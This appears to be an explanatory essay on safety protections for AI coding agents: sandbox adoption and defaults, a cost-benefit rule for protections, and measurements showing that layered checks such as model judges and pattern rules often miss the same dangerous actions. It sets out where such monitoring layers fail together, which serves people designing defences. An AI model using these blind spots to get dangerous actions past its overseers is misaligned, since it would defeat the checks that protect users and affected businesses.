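Among the 33 current and former users, the most common complaints were setting up tools and logins again (8), networking problems (8), and slow or awkward file sharing (7). Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty. A third of the agent users worked in security, and Prasakis expects adoption among developers in general to be well below 38%.

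Default settings probably matter a great deal, since most people who don't use a sandbox have never thought about whether to use one. Zhong and colleagues compared six major coding harnesses. Three left the sandbox off until the user enabled it, two enabled it by default but offered to rerun blocked commands without it, and one had none. Sandboxes poorly suited to the work contributed to 41 of the 290 reports. Some blocked legitimate tests and builds, and repeated offers to rerun commands outside the sandbox led users to switch it off.

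Many developers also go without other protections. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 63% of developers required approval or a warning before risky actions and 53% restricted the agent's access, but only 20% logged or audited its actions. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

### When a protection pays

Developers who think a sandbox is not worth the effort may be right about their own work. A protection pays for itself on average if

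(p₀ − p₁) × L > c

where p₀ is the chance of damage in one run without the protection, p₁ is the chance with it, L is the loss, and c is the cost of the protection per run. That cost includes people's time and any useful work that the protection blocks.

The numbers in the rest of this calculation are invented. If a run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $50,000 loss, the expected loss is $5 per run. A protection that halves the chance is worth $2.50 per run. If a developer's time costs $60 an hour, answering one ten-second prompt costs about 17 cents and answering 32 costs $5.33. The 32 prompts would therefore cost more than they save, even if they halved the chance of damage.

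The answer changes with the loss. Suppose a throwaway coding task and a change to a production database both have a 1 in 1,000 chance of going badly wrong. The coding task would lose $50 of work, and the database change would cost the company $200,000. The expected losses are 5 cents and $200 per run:

| Protection and its assumed effect | Cost per run | Worth on the throwaway task | Worth on the database |
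|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that halves the chance | $0.01 | $0.025 | $100 |
| One prompt that cuts the chance by 10% | $0.17 | $0.005 | $20 |
| 32 prompts that cut the chance by 15% | $5.33 | $0.0075 | $30 |
| Separate backup that cuts the loss by 90% | $1.00 | $0.045 | $180 |

Only the sandbox saves more than it costs on the throwaway task. On the database, each protection saves more than it costs if the company uses it alone. The backup cuts the expected loss there from $200 to $20. With the backup in place, the 32 prompts are worth only $3, less than they cost, while the single prompt is worth $2, more than it costs.

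Setup costs can reverse the result. Two hours of setup at $60 an hour cost $120, which is 12 cents per run over 1,000 runs but $12 per run over 10. A sandbox that is already built into the agent and needs no adjustment is therefore worth using even for tasks that wouldn't justify installing one.

Operators rarely know the chance of damage, but they can use the rule to calculate how often a protection has to prevent a loss to pay for itself. A protection that costs 1 cent per run pays for itself if it prevents one $50,000 loss in 5 million runs. The 32 prompts would have to prevent one such loss in about 9,400 runs.

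The rule uses averages, so it suits a company that can absorb the occasional loss. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost its database should spend more than it would under the rule. The loss also has to include harm to other people, such as the rental businesses that depended on the PocketOS database and lost a day's work when it disappeared.

### Why two layers can miss the same mistake

The table also shows why it is risky to judge each protection separately. Engineers often put several in a row so that one can catch what another misses, an approach called defence in depth. As with an original and its backup, multiplying the two failure rates gives the right answer only if the layers fail independently. If the first layer misses a dangerous action with probability m₁ and the second with probability m₂, then

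P(both miss) = m₁ × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

and the second factor can be far larger than m₂ if both layers have trouble with the same actions.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this on 560 written examples of agent actions that a check should block. The checks were language models acting as judges and a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action:

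| Pair of checks | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When the first judge missed an action, the second missed it too about half the time. Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

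Here P is the measured rate at which both checks miss, and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. Two judges are equivalent to about 1.3 layers, and the rules with one judge to about 2.1. For the break-even rule, this means that if the first judge leaves an expected loss of $1 per run, adding a second judge removes about 51 cents of it. Adding the rules instead removes about 88 cents, even though the rules are less accurate alone.

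A layer can also become more accurate without improving the combination. An extra package of rules reduced the rule set's misses by 20%, but the judges already caught all of the additional actions. Yang's results probably overstate how well the rules work, since the rules' developers had tuned or patched them on two of the three collections of examples. On the third, the rules missed about half of the dangerous actions. The examples also did not come from attackers trying to evade the checks.

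Shared blind spots are an old problem in software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Models may share blind spots for the same reason, or some actions may be hard for anyone to judge. Yang's data could not distinguish between these explanations.

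Human reviewers do not necessarily catch the dangerous commands that an automatic check misses. Going by the published counts from Anthropic's test, testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that auto mode blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's blocks would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

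A shop could protect its refund agent with a format check, a sandbox, a second model that reads the agent's plan and a person who approves the payment. If each independently stopped 90% of mistakes, only 1 in 10,000 would get through. But all four would probably let this refund through, because the format check accepts any four-digit number, the sandbox permits the payment service, and the second model and the person both read 4871 from the agent's own text. A single rule that compares the request with the order record would block it.
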